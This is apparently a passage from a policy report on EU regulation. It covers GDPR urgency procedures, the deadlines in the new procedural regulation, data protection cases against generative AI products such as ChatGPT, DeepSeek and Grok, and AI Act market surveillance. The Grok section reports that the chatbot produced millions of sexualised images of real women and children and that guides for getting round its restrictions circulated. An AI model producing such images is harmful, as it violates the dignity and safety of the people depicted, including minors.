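| 14 July 2023 | Norway orders a three-month ban for users in Norway | 0 |
| 26 September 2023 | Norway asks the EDPB for final measures covering the whole EEA | 74 |
| 27 October 2023 | The EDPB tells the DPC to ban the practice across the EEA within two weeks | 105 |
| 10 November 2023 | The two weeks end | 119 |

These dates come from EDPB press releases that EFDPO, a federation of data protection officers, republished as *EDPB publishes urgent binding decision regarding Meta* and *EDPB Urgent Binding Decision on processing of personal data for behavioural advertising* (2023). Meta fought the ban in a Norwegian court and lost. It also filed several administrative complaints, according to the German blog datenschutz notizen.

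Norway obtained an instruction for the whole EEA 105 days after its own order, while the complaint about Facebook took 1,681 days to reach a decision. The comparison makes the urgent route look faster than it is, because Norway could build on what the authorities had settled during those 1,681 days. The EDPB took 31 days to answer Norway's request, probably because its two-week limit starts only once the file is complete.

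Authorities seldom use Article 66, partly because of the legal threshold. When the EDPB announced the Meta decision, it called the procedure "a derogation from the usual cooperation procedure" for exceptional circumstances. Most large data protection cases concern practices that have gone on for years, so it is hard to argue that one has suddenly become urgent. Norway could point to a final decision that, in its view, Meta was not following.

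An urgent measure also takes a lot of work for a limited result. It protects people in one country for three months, then lapses unless the EDPB agrees to final measures. Meanwhile, the authority may have to defend it in court against a multinational, as Norway's did. By acting, the authority also in effect criticises the lead authority, whose cooperation it needs in other cases, for being too slow.

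The new regulation *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) will tighten the timetable from April 2027. An authority will have to send its request at least four weeks before its own temporary measures expire. The EDPB's chair will then have one week to register a complete request and the board two weeks to decide, which leaves the lead authority about a week to adopt final measures before the temporary ones expire. This should prevent a gap in protection, but it gives the requesting authority only about two months to build its case.

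### The DPC's route to the High Court

Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 gives the DPC its own emergency power. If it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's use of data until it has taken further steps. It must notify the company of the application.

The DPC first used this power in 2024, against X over the training of Grok. The Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* reports that the case ended when X agreed to follow permanently an undertaking about the data of its EU and EEA users. Because the DPC is the lead authority, its application protected users in every member state. Norway could not achieve this without the EDPB.

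However, the power only helps if the DPC itself believes that a company is breaking the law. In the Facebook case it did not believe this on the main question, and in its 2021 draft it accepted that the company could rely on its contract with users. Article 66 remains the only urgent route for authorities that disagree with the lead authority.

### How complaints will start and end

These powers do not speed up ordinary cases. The European Commission proposed common procedural rules for those cases in July 2023. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 will apply from 2 April 2027 (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*), almost 45 months after the proposal.

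The new investigation rules will cover only complaints lodged and inquiries opened after that date, so the 53 cross-border inquiries that the DPC had open at the end of 2025 will continue without a deadline. The dispute rules will cover any case that an authority refers to the EDPB after that date, however old the case is.

A cross-border complaint will be admissible if it contains the complainant's name and contact details, information that helps identify the company, and a description of the alleged breach. An organisation that complains must also prove that it is properly constituted and, if it acts for a particular person, that the person has authorised it. Authorities may not ask for further information before accepting a complaint, although national formalities such as language and signature still apply.

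The authority that receives a complaint has two weeks to reject it as incomplete, and its view on admissibility binds the lead authority. Under this rule, the DPC could not have reopened the admissibility of complaints that the Norwegian and Czech authorities had already accepted. The receiving authority must forward an admissible complaint within six weeks, and the presumed lead authority then has six weeks to confirm its role or refer a disagreement about that role to the EDPB.

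Complaints about individual rights, such as the right to a copy of one's data, can end in early resolution. If the authority has evidence that the company has fixed the problem, it tells the complainant that the complaint no longer has a purpose. The case closes unless the complainant objects within four weeks. According to Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, this differs from Irish amicable resolution because the authority decides the matter itself instead of helping the two sides agree.

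The right to object partly addresses noyb's allegation that the DPC closes complaints without the complainant's consent. But a complainant who overlooks the letter loses the case, and EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) criticises early resolution for lacking strong procedural guarantees. The lead authority can still investigate the company over the same conduct, for example if the problem keeps coming back.

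Straightforward cases can go through a simple cooperation procedure, which has a 12-month limit for the draft decision. The lead authority can use it if there is no reasonable doubt about the scope and the case does not need closer cooperation, for instance because earlier decisions answer the main questions. It can then skip some of the formal exchanges with other authorities, but it must still hear the company and let the complainant comment. If even one other authority objects within two weeks, the case returns to the ordinary procedure. In principle, the simple procedure is not for cases that affect many people in several countries or raise a general legal question, so the complaints about Facebook and Instagram would not have qualified.

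### Settling the scope early

In other cases, the lead authority must send the concerned authorities a "summary of key issues" within three months of confirming its role. The summary gives the main facts, the GDPR provisions at stake and, where possible, the measures the authority is considering. The concerned authorities have four weeks to comment and the lead authority has four weeks to reply. The lead authority can extend either period by two weeks. If they still disagree about the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the lead authority must ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision.

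Under the new rules, the authorities in the Facebook case could have raised the question of sensitive data in the autumn of 2018, before the DPC spent three years on a narrower investigation.

In return, an authority that does not comment at this stage can generally object to the scope later only if the lead authority fails to investigate what the authorities agreed, or if new elements show a significant risk to people's rights. This rule saves time at the end of a case, but authorities with few staff will have to notice omissions within weeks, when they know least about the facts.

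The EDPB can rule early on scope only in cases that began with a complaint. A lead authority that opens an inquiry on its own initiative must still circulate a summary, but it does not have to take a disagreement about scope to the EDPB at that point. It therefore keeps some of its current advantage in choosing what to investigate.

### The 15-month limit

The lead authority must submit its draft decision within 15 months of confirming its role. It can extend this limit once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. The other authorities can object to the extension, but the lead authority makes the final decision. The time limit is paused while the EDPB settles a dispute about scope.

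The regulation also gives the lead authority three months after the period for objections ends to revise its draft or refer the case to the EDPB. In the French case against Accor, 26 months passed between the first draft and the referral. Under the new rules, the French authority would have had to do one or the other every few months, although it could still have revised its draft more than once.

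For a disputed case with no extension and no revised draft, the limits add up as follows:

*6 weeks + 6 weeks + 15 months + 4 weeks + 3 months + 4 weeks + 2 weeks + 2½ months + 1 month ≈ 27 months*

These limits cover, in order, forwarding the complaint, confirming the lead authority, submitting the draft, raising objections, responding to them, the EDPB's check of the objections, a hearing, the EDPB's decision and the final decision. A full extension raises the total to about 39 months, compared with the 55 months the Facebook complaint took.

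The next table applies the limits to that complaint. It uses the actual date on which Austria forwarded the complaint, 30 May 2018, and assumes that the DPC took its full six weeks to confirm its role.

| Step | Limit under the new rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authority confirms its role | 11 July 2018 | The DPC opened its inquiry on 20 August 2018 |
| Summary of key issues | 11 October 2018 | No such step existed |
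| Draft decision | 11 October 2019 | 6 October 2021 |
| Draft decision after a full extension | 11 October 2020 | 6 October 2021 |

The draft came 726 days after the basic limit and 360 days after the extended one. In May 2020, seven months after the basic limit, the DPC said that the inquiry had just reached the "decision-making phase", according to the Lincoln Daily News article *Privacy activist Schrems calls on EU authorities to get Irish watchdog moving*.

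The three long waits for the DPC in this case total 731 days, almost exactly the length of the overrun. To meet the basic limit, the DPC would have had to eliminate them, which is unrealistic because drafting the documents takes time. To meet the extended limit, it would have had to halve them. The limits are therefore demanding but not impossible to meet, at least in a case with undisputed facts.

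The 15-month limit is less clear for inquiries that a regulator opens on its own initiative, such as those into TikTok's data transfers to China and Grok's training data. The new rules apply to such inquiries, but the 15 months start when the lead authority confirms its role, and the regulation describes that step only for complaints. Unless the EDPB or a court clarifies when the period starts, some of the largest cases may have no clear deadline.

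### If the authority misses the limit

A late decision is still valid, which is sensible because otherwise a company could escape a fine if the regulator was slow. The GDPR already lets complainants sue an authority for failing to handle their complaint. Until now, the authority could point to its regular progress updates in its defence. Under the new regulation, the court must also consider whether the authority submitted its draft and adopted its final decision on time, allowing for any extension.

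The regulation does not say what the court should order or how quickly it must rule. It also creates no new right to sue. According to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*, Parliament's negotiating position would have let people sue their local authority for not using its powers to hold the lead authority to the procedure. As things stand, a complainant in Lisbon whose case is stuck in Dublin will probably have to sue in Ireland, because the GDPR requires people to sue an authority in the courts of its own country.

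Other authorities gain a stronger remedy. If the lead authority extends the limit, a concerned authority can warn it that people's rights need protection. If the extended limit then passes without a draft decision, that authority can order temporary measures in its own country under Article 66 without having to prove urgency. Had this rule applied in the Facebook case, Austria or Norway could have ordered such measures in October 2020, 33 months before Norway's actual ban.

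This presumption of urgency applies only after an extension, not when a lead authority lets the first 15 months pass without one. The regulation therefore gives other authorities less help against a lead authority that ignores the deadline than against one that formally extends it.

### What the deadlines may cost

Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's data protection commissioners, broadly supports the regulation but told IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, that he feared the time limits would draw staff away from more proactive work. About 45% of the DPC's staff were already working on complaints, not counting those on large-scale enforcement.

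The DPC's figures support this concern. In 2025 it would have had to conclude one and a half times as many cross-border complaints as it did just to stop the backlog growing. Most complaints should meet the deadlines, since they usually settle in time. The difficult ones are likely to need extra staff, whom the DPC would have to hire or move from other work.

Other governments had similar worries. In the Council of the EU's *Statement by the Czech Republic* (2025), the Czech government welcomed the regulation but regretted its "rigid deadlines" and the demands on authorities' staff. In a statement attached to the same document, Estonia doubted that the text was clear enough and expected more administrative work for everyone involved.

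Other critics consider the limits too generous. Noyb's *EU pledged to improve GDPR cooperation*, written during the negotiations, reported that authorities took about eight months on average to reach a decision, and about four and a half in countries that already had a deadline. Parliament had proposed three months for simple cases and up to nine for others, while the Council reportedly wanted up to 33. Noyb also warned that the drafts would create roughly ten types of procedure. IAPP's *EU reaches provisional agreement to speed up cross-border GDPR enforcement* reports that noyb said in May 2025 it was considering an action to annul the law.

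Noyb's criticism is reasonable for simple complaints, because a 12-month limit is longer than the eight-month average it cites and an overstretched authority may treat the limit as a target. But that average is a poor guide to cases against large platforms, which are a small share of the total and would take years without a limit. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) considers 15 months tight for a complex cross-border investigation.

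The shorter average in countries with deadlines suggests that deadlines work, though those countries may also have easier cases. The new regulation requires the EDPB to publish the average duration of concluded cases every year, but this will not provide much better evidence because it leaves out the cases that are stuck.

### Cases and stages without a deadline

Purely domestic cases fall outside the regulation, so the Tullamore hospital case would still have had no deadline under the new rules. Such cases could become slower, because the DPC has good reason to put aside a domestic inquiry with no deadline when a complaint is about to exceed its limit. National legislatures could set their own deadlines for domestic cases, as many already have.

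The regulation also does not limit how long courts may take. Its recitals, which are explanatory and not binding, say that companies and complainants should preferably challenge procedural steps only together with the final decision, unless a step irreversibly affects their rights. If Irish courts follow this advice, companies will find it harder to bring suits like Meta's December 2025 challenge to a preliminary draft. Appeals against final decisions will continue as before.

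If the DPC and the other authorities had met the new limits without an extension in the Facebook case, they would have finished at least 28 months earlier. By April 2026, Meta's appeal against the fine had lasted longer than that. The time saved would have mattered more for the order to change the advertising, which the DPC could have issued in the second half of 2020.

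## Data protection cases against generative AI

The new procedural deadlines come too late for the cases that data protection authorities have already brought against generative AI, software that learns from very large collections of text or images and produces new ones. Those cases are still a good test of how quickly the authorities act. Launch dates are public, journalists covered the products from the first day, and the authorities already supervised several of the companies, so they usually detected possible violations quickly.

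Data protection law applies to generative AI products because their training material includes personal data, such as social media posts and web pages that name people. Chatbots can also make statements about real people, and some of those statements are false.

| Case and authority | Start of the product or practice | First regulatory act | Interim result | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
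| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 November 2022 | Block, 30 March 2023 | Block lifted after changes, 28 April 2023 | €15 million fine, 2 November 2024; annulled 18 March 2026 |
| Google's PaLM 2, Ireland | 10 May 2023 | Inquiry, 12 September 2024 | None | None |
| X posts used to train Grok, Ireland | 7 May 2024 | High Court application, August 2024 | Undertaking, August 2024, permanent from September | None; inquiry opened 11 April 2025 |
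| Meta's AI training, Ireland | Planned for 26 June 2024 | Talks before the planned start | Pause, 14 June 2024; training began 27 May 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek, Italy | January 2025 | Questions to the company, 28 January 2025 | Block, 30 January 2025 | None; block still in force in March 2026 |
| Grok's sexualised images, Ireland | Late 2025 | Talks, then inquiry, 17 February 2026 | None | None |
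| Grok's sexualised images, European Commission | Late 2025 | Formal case, 26 January 2026 | None | None by 3 December 2026 |

When authorities obtained interim results, they did so within days or weeks of acting. Only one of the seven cases has produced a finding that a company broke the law. That finding came 19 months after the first order, and a court has since annulled it.

### ChatGPT in Italy

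On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land (2026). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using the personal data of people in Italy, and the company took the chatbot offline there. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so it had no lead authority and the Garante could act without consulting anyone.

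Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted 29 days. During it, OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without these safeguards four months before the block and added them within weeks of losing the Italian market, which is good evidence that the block caused the change.

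The Garante then did not adopt its decision until 2 November 2024, and announced it on 20 December. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the main findings were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach or checked minors' ages. It fined the company €15 million and, using a power for the first time, ordered a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in print and online.

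OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, which suspended it on 21 March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a note by the law firm that acted for OpenAI, confirms that the campaign order was annulled along with the fine. In its reasons, published on 28 May 2026, the court held that the Italian authority had no competence to judge the company, but did not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches. The ruling rests almost entirely on the question of competence, according to a second article by PPC Land (2026).

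The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT. OpenAI opened an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Garante was still investigating, and so came under the one-stop shop. The taskforce wrote in a footnote to its May 2024 report that authorities should transfer pending proceedings about continuing infringements to the lead authority, now Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The Garante issued its fine about nine months after the subsidiary opened.

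If a practice is ongoing, transferring the case to a lead authority brings the usual benefits of the one-stop shop. But the Garante mostly punished conduct from ChatGPT's first months, when OpenAI had no lead authority and every national authority was competent. If a company can move a case by opening an office during the investigation, the authority that started early loses its work, and the new lead authority has to start from a file it did not compile.

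In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled the €746 million fine that the country's data protection authority had imposed on Amazon in 2021 over targeted advertising. The court largely upheld the findings of breach but criticised how the authority had assessed fault and proportionality, so the authority can correct its reasoning and decide again. The Garante, by contrast, cannot fix a lack of competence by rewriting its decision. In March 2026 it said it had to see the Rome court's reasons before considering an appeal.

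The other European investigations of ChatGPT's launch have produced no final decision. Spain, Poland, France and several German states all looked into the chatbot in 2023. The French authority had at least five complaints, and the Polish one was responding to a security researcher about whom ChatGPT had invented biographical details. In April 2024 noyb complained in Austria that the chatbot's statements about people were inaccurate. The taskforce offered only "preliminary views". According to an article by the Cross-Border Data Forum, a representative of another authority said on a call shortly after the Italian fine that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently, but it had not appeared by March 2026. The article suggests that the move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen some of these cases, which is plausible but hard to confirm from outside.

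The Garante also moved quickly to block Replika, a virtual companion chatbot from the American company Luka, but took much longer to rule on the case. It blocked the service in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, 26 months later.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek attracted millions of users to its chatbot in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked what personal data the company collected, from which sources and for what purpose. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante blocked the service on 30 January.

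Italy's block on DeepSeek was still in force more than a year later. It is in effect the final result for Italian users, since DeepSeek never made the kind of changes that ended the ChatGPT block. OpenAI wanted to return to Italy and negotiated. When a company does neither, a block keeps its product off one market but does little for people elsewhere whose data may already be in the model.

DeepSeek had no EU establishment either, so each authority could act only for its own country. In June 2025 the Berlin authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it from their German app stores.

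### Meta's training on public posts

Meta planned to start training its AI models on 26 June 2024, using public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. On 14 June, after talks with the DPC, it agreed to pause. This was the earliest intervention in the table because it came before training began. As Meta's lead authority, the DPC obtained the pause for the whole EU at once.

Meta started the training on 27 May 2025, a little over 11 months after the pause. By then it had rewritten its notices to users, improved the objection form, and added technical safeguards to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum considered that the conditions bore "little resemblance" to the original plan. However, Meta still relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so it used the posts of everyone who did not object, whereas its critics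 wanted it to ask for consent first. The pause led to better safeguards, but the DPC did not issue a formal decision on whether the practice was lawful.

The nearest thing to a ruling came from the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany. In May 2025 the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked it for an injunction to stop Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May, four days before Meta's start date. It found provisionally that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, and noted that this matched the DPC's assessment. The Hamburg data protection authority had meanwhile opened its own urgency procedure against Meta, which it dropped a few days later.

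The court case was much faster than any regulator's inquiry because it was an injunction case. In such cases, a court decides on a preliminary view of the law, without the full evidence that a final judgment needs, and its decision does not bind courts in other countries.

### The EDPB's opinion on AI models

During Meta's pause, on 4 September 2024, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on questions that every authority would face with AI models. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December, 104 days later. The GDPR allows eight weeks for such an opinion and six more for complex subjects, counted from the day the file is complete.

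The DPC asked when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, how a company can show that legitimate interest is a suitable legal basis for developing a model and for using it, and what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully.

The first question matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Some developers argued that models contain no personal data because they consist only of numerical parameters. The EDPB did not accept this as a general rule, since researchers have extracted training data from models. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant, taking into account all means reasonably likely to be used. The authority has to check this for each model using the developer's documentation and tests.

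The EDPB applied its usual three-step test for legitimate interest. First, the company must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users. Second, it must need the personal data for that purpose, meaning that no less intrusive method would work. Third, the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest. This last step depends largely on what people could reasonably expect, for example whether they had made the data public themselves and whether they knew that a company might train on it. Safeguards such as an easy way to object can change the outcome in the company's favour.

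The answer on unlawful training matters most for slow enforcement. If the same company later uses a model that still contains personal data, the authority must judge case by case how far the original breach affects that use. If another company adopts the model, it should have checked whether the developer trained it lawfully. But if the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make that operation unlawful. A developer that trains a model unlawfully in 2024 and can prove by 2028 that it is anonymous may therefore keep the product, although it can still be fined for the training.

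Authorities have strong remedies in principle. The EDPB listed fines, temporary limits on data use, and deleting part of the dataset or even the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate. Proportionality becomes harder to show over time, because many businesses may have built products on the model by the end of a long inquiry.

The EDPB gave authorities a common method in three and a half months, which is fast for a European body. But nearly every answer it gave depends on the facts of the individual model, so an authority still has to run the same kind of investigation. The EDPB also left out several subjects, including sensitive data such as health information, automated decisions about individuals, and the impact assessments that companies must carry out before risky uses of data.

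### The open Irish inquiries

X began using its European users' public posts to train Grok on 7 May 2024. The DPC went to the High Court three months later, in early August, and X agreed within days to suspend its use of the data it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The agreement became permanent in September.

The undertaking dealt with one batch of data, and because the parties settled, no judge ruled on whether X could train on its users' posts at all. Seven months later, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into that question and into the information X had given its users. The inquiry was still at the fact-finding stage at the end of 2025. If it takes 43 months, as the DPC's first TikTok inquiry did, the DPC will decide in November 2028, about four and a half years after the training started.

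The inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 is older. Google released this language model on 10 May 2023, and the DPC opened the inquiry 16 months later to establish whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop it. By then Google had moved its chatbot to a newer model, Gemini. The DPC does not list the inquiry among the large cross-border cases that it says reached a key stage in 2025. Waiting for the EDPB's opinion is unlikely to explain this, because the EDPB left impact assessments out of that opinion.

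Google's fine over location data accounts for nearly all of the rise in the DPC's total fines in 2026, so neither inquiry had led to a large fine by September of that year.

The DPC continued to obtain quick results outside its inquiries. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reported that X had stopped training its models on information about other people that it gathered through Grok Bot, an AI agent. Such an agent acts on a user's behalf and may read the user's messages, including those from people who have never heard of it. In a statement on 4 December, the DPC recorded several companies' promises not to train on private messages and called such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. Talks about sensitive data, such as health information, were continuing.

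### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X found that they could alter photographs of real people by giving Grok a short instruction. Many asked it to undress women or place them in sexual poses, and some did the same with pictures of children. Grok produced millions of sexualised images within weeks (Euronews, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

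Jaruszewski (2026) reported on 7 January, in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes. Later that month xAI announced technical restrictions. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), after the company had already modified the image function. Ireland's Data Protection Commission notified X of its inquiry on 16 February, after weeks of talks (JURIST, *Ireland opens investigation into X’s Grok images*).

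Both bodies acted quickly for European regulators, counting from the first reports. But most of the harm had already happened by the time they acted, and the restrictions came before the formal cases, so the cases cannot have caused them. Public outrage and the prospect of legal action are more likely causes, and the talks with the DPC may have helped.

The restrictions also had gaps. In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported on a Wired investigation that had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. The article also reported that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market filing. That sum covers Grok's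 legal risks in general and is not a forecast of a European fine.

The DPC is examining whether X handled people's personal data lawfully when Grok altered and published their pictures, while the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), this includes whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before it introduced functions with a critical effect on the platform's risks. The DSA therefore already had a safeguard that applied before such a launch, although it depends on the platform to carry out the assessment.

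Vergnolle's examination of X's risk reports suggests that the safeguard failed well before the images appeared. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, although the chatbot was part of the platform. In one report, X acknowledged that child abuse material was a difficult area but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have included it. If so, the omission was visible in documents the Commission receives. The Commission had also been asking about Grok for months. On 19 September 2025 it sent X a request for information, partly about antisemitic posts by the chatbot, IT-Online reported.

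On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened its case against X, Vergnolle wrote that the outcome would show whether the DSA can be enforced at all, because there is little doubt that child abuse images are illegal. A ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week under the amended AI Act, and Vergnolle asks whether the EU would do better to enforce the rules it already had. Under the DSA, however, the Commission has to prove that X's risk assessment was inadequate, which requires internal documents and a judgment about what X should have foreseen, whereas an authority applying a ban mainly needs to show what the tool does.

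A faster decision against X would also leave much of the problem unsolved. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites known for manipulated sexual images for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women. That count is broad: only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while others turned up on pages advertising "nudifier" apps or in leftover search results. Most of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU, to which the DSA's strictest duties do not apply. *Targeted and Ignored* also notes that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas new rules in the United States and Britain require removal within 48 hours.

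### What the quick steps changed

In at least two cases, the early interventions did more than delay the companies. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT outlasted the Italian fine, and Meta's safeguards were in place when its training began. In both cases the regulator controlled something the company wanted soon. OpenAI wanted to return to the market, and Meta wanted an undisturbed launch. The companies also gave up little by making the changes, because they could keep their products.

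X's record is less encouraging. It settled with the DPC over its users' posts in 2024, faced an inquiry into the same practice in 2025, and stopped using Grok Bot's data in November 2026 only after the regulator intervened again. The data differed each time, so X did not necessarily break its undertaking. But even after giving it, X evidently saw little reason to consult the regulator before using new data.

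*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Data Protection Commission's review of its work with AI developers from 2021 to 2025, describes its early contact with companies as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Companies bring a product to the regulator before launch, and the regulator recommends changes. The review records a significant rise in such contacts, driven partly by generative AI. Because taking part is voluntary, the approach probably works least well with companies that would rather launch first and settle any case later.

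Informal results also leave other companies unsure what the law requires. When Meta agreed to improve its objection form, a competitor could not tell which of the improvements were legally required. The DPC has now said that training on private messages is unlawful, but only in a press statement, which no company can appeal and no court has examined. A reasoned decision would settle the point for the whole industry, so it would be useful even where a company has behaved well. Authorities have published extensive guidance on collecting web data and training models, but a company that ignores it risks little until an authority enforces the underlying law.

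### The price of acting separately

Italy moved quickly because it acted alone, but this left users and companies with different rules in different countries. For 29 days in 2023, people in Italy could not officially use ChatGPT, which was available in France and Austria. DeepSeek's exclusion has lasted far longer. Italian users and businesses lost access to services they wanted, while people in countries whose authorities had not acted also benefited from OpenAI's changes.

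A uniform response would probably not have come in time, though. OpenAI had no lead authority in March 2023, and the taskforce that the other authorities set up took 13 months to publish preliminary views. National action was inconsistent mainly because only one authority was ready to act. In Meta's case, the one-stop shop avoided this inconsistency because the pause covered every member state, but it also gave the Hamburg authority little room to insist on a stricter view than the Irish authority's.

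The Rome judgment makes it riskier for a data protection authority to be the first to bring a case against a foreign AI company. The authority may spend a year and a half building the case, then lose jurisdiction as soon as the company opens an office in another member state. It can still block the company's service while the company has no European establishment. Once the office opens, the authority would need the urgency procedure, which allows measures lasting up to three months in its own country.

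## National enforcement of the AI Act

A court in Rome annulled the Italian data protection authority's fine against OpenAI because the authority had no competence over the company. Disputes over competence should be rarer under the AI Act, because in most cases any member state can act against a risky AI system on its own market, wherever the company has its headquarters.

Suppose a company in Dublin sells employers in Ireland, Germany, Italy, Finland and Austria software that ranks job applicants. It built the software on a language model it licenses from another company. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk system, so the Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems will apply to the Dublin company's software.

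### Who checks the hiring tool

Each member state needs at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the independent organisations that test AI systems. An approved organisation becomes a "notified body" once the authority has reported it to the Commission and the other member states. Notified bodies examine systems before companies sell them, so they are part of ex ante control.

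The Dublin company will assess its hiring tool's compliance itself, without a notified body. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries implement the Act, outside assessment applies to some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and to products that already need it under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. The company must also write technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark, and enter the tool in an EU database. No regulator has to approve the tool before employers start using it.

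From 2 December 2027, certain users of high-risk AI systems, including some employers, will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them and send the results to the market surveillance authority, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). These assessments could alert the authority to problems before anyone complains.

The market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can monitor them remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand changes and impose penalties. With the hiring tool's data sets, for example, it could check whether the software had learned from past decisions that favoured men.

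Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a rejected applicant, can complain to the authority. But Article 85 only requires the authority to take complaints into account in its surveillance work and to handle them under its own procedures. It has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to go to court if the authority does not respond within three months.

### From a suspected risk to a ban

Articles 79 to 81 set out what an authority must do about a system that may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces them in full in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its marked-up copy of the Act.

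Suppose a trade union in Milan complains that a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. If Italy's market surveillance authority, the National Cybersecurity Agency, has sufficient reason to think the tool poses a risk, it must evaluate whether the tool complies with the Act. Because discrimination concerns fundamental rights, the agency must also inform the Italian bodies that protect those rights and cooperate with them. The Act sets no time limit for this evaluation.

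If the agency finds a breach, it must require the company to correct the tool, withdraw it from the market or recall it by a deadline the agency sets, which can be no more than 15 working days away. The agency must also report its findings to the Commission and the other member states, because the problem extends beyond Italy. The company has to correct the tool in all five countries.

If the company does not do enough in time, the agency must ban or restrict the tool in Italy and notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the Italian measure counts as justified, and the other states must also take appropriate measures, such as withdrawing the tool from their markets.

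If the Finnish authority has tested the tool, found no bias and objects to the ban, the Commission consults the Italian agency and the company. It must decide whether the ban is justified within six months of Italy's notification. If the Commission agrees with Italy, every member state must restrict the tool. If it agrees with Finland, Italy must lift its ban.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Limit for practices the Act prohibits |
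|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | National authority | None | None |
| Corrective action | Company | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| National ban or restriction, and notice to the others | National authority | Notice "without undue delay" | Notice "without undue delay" |
| Objections | Other states or the Commission | 3 months from the notice | 30 days from the notice |
| Decision on a disputed measure | Commission | 6 months from the notice | 60 days from the notice |

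After the evaluation, a disputed ban can take this long to settle, leaving aside the steps that have no fixed limit:

*3 weeks + 6 months ≈ 7 months*

An undisputed ban would be ready to extend to the other countries in just under four months.

The shorter time limits for prohibited practices now cover tools that undress people in photographs, but they do not shorten the evaluation. The ban is easy to apply to an app built for this purpose. According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), it applies to other image generators only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An authority would have to examine those safeguards and compare them with the state of the art, which could take months.

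If a company has classified its tool as not high-risk, for example on the ground that it only puts CVs into a standard format, Article 80 requires the authority to evaluate that classification first. The authority does so with the help of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which were still a draft when the consultation on them closed in July 2026. If the authority decides that the tool is high-risk, it can set a deadline for compliance, but Article 80 does not cap the deadline at 15 days. A company can therefore gain time by choosing the lower category, although it faces a fine if it did so to avoid the rules.

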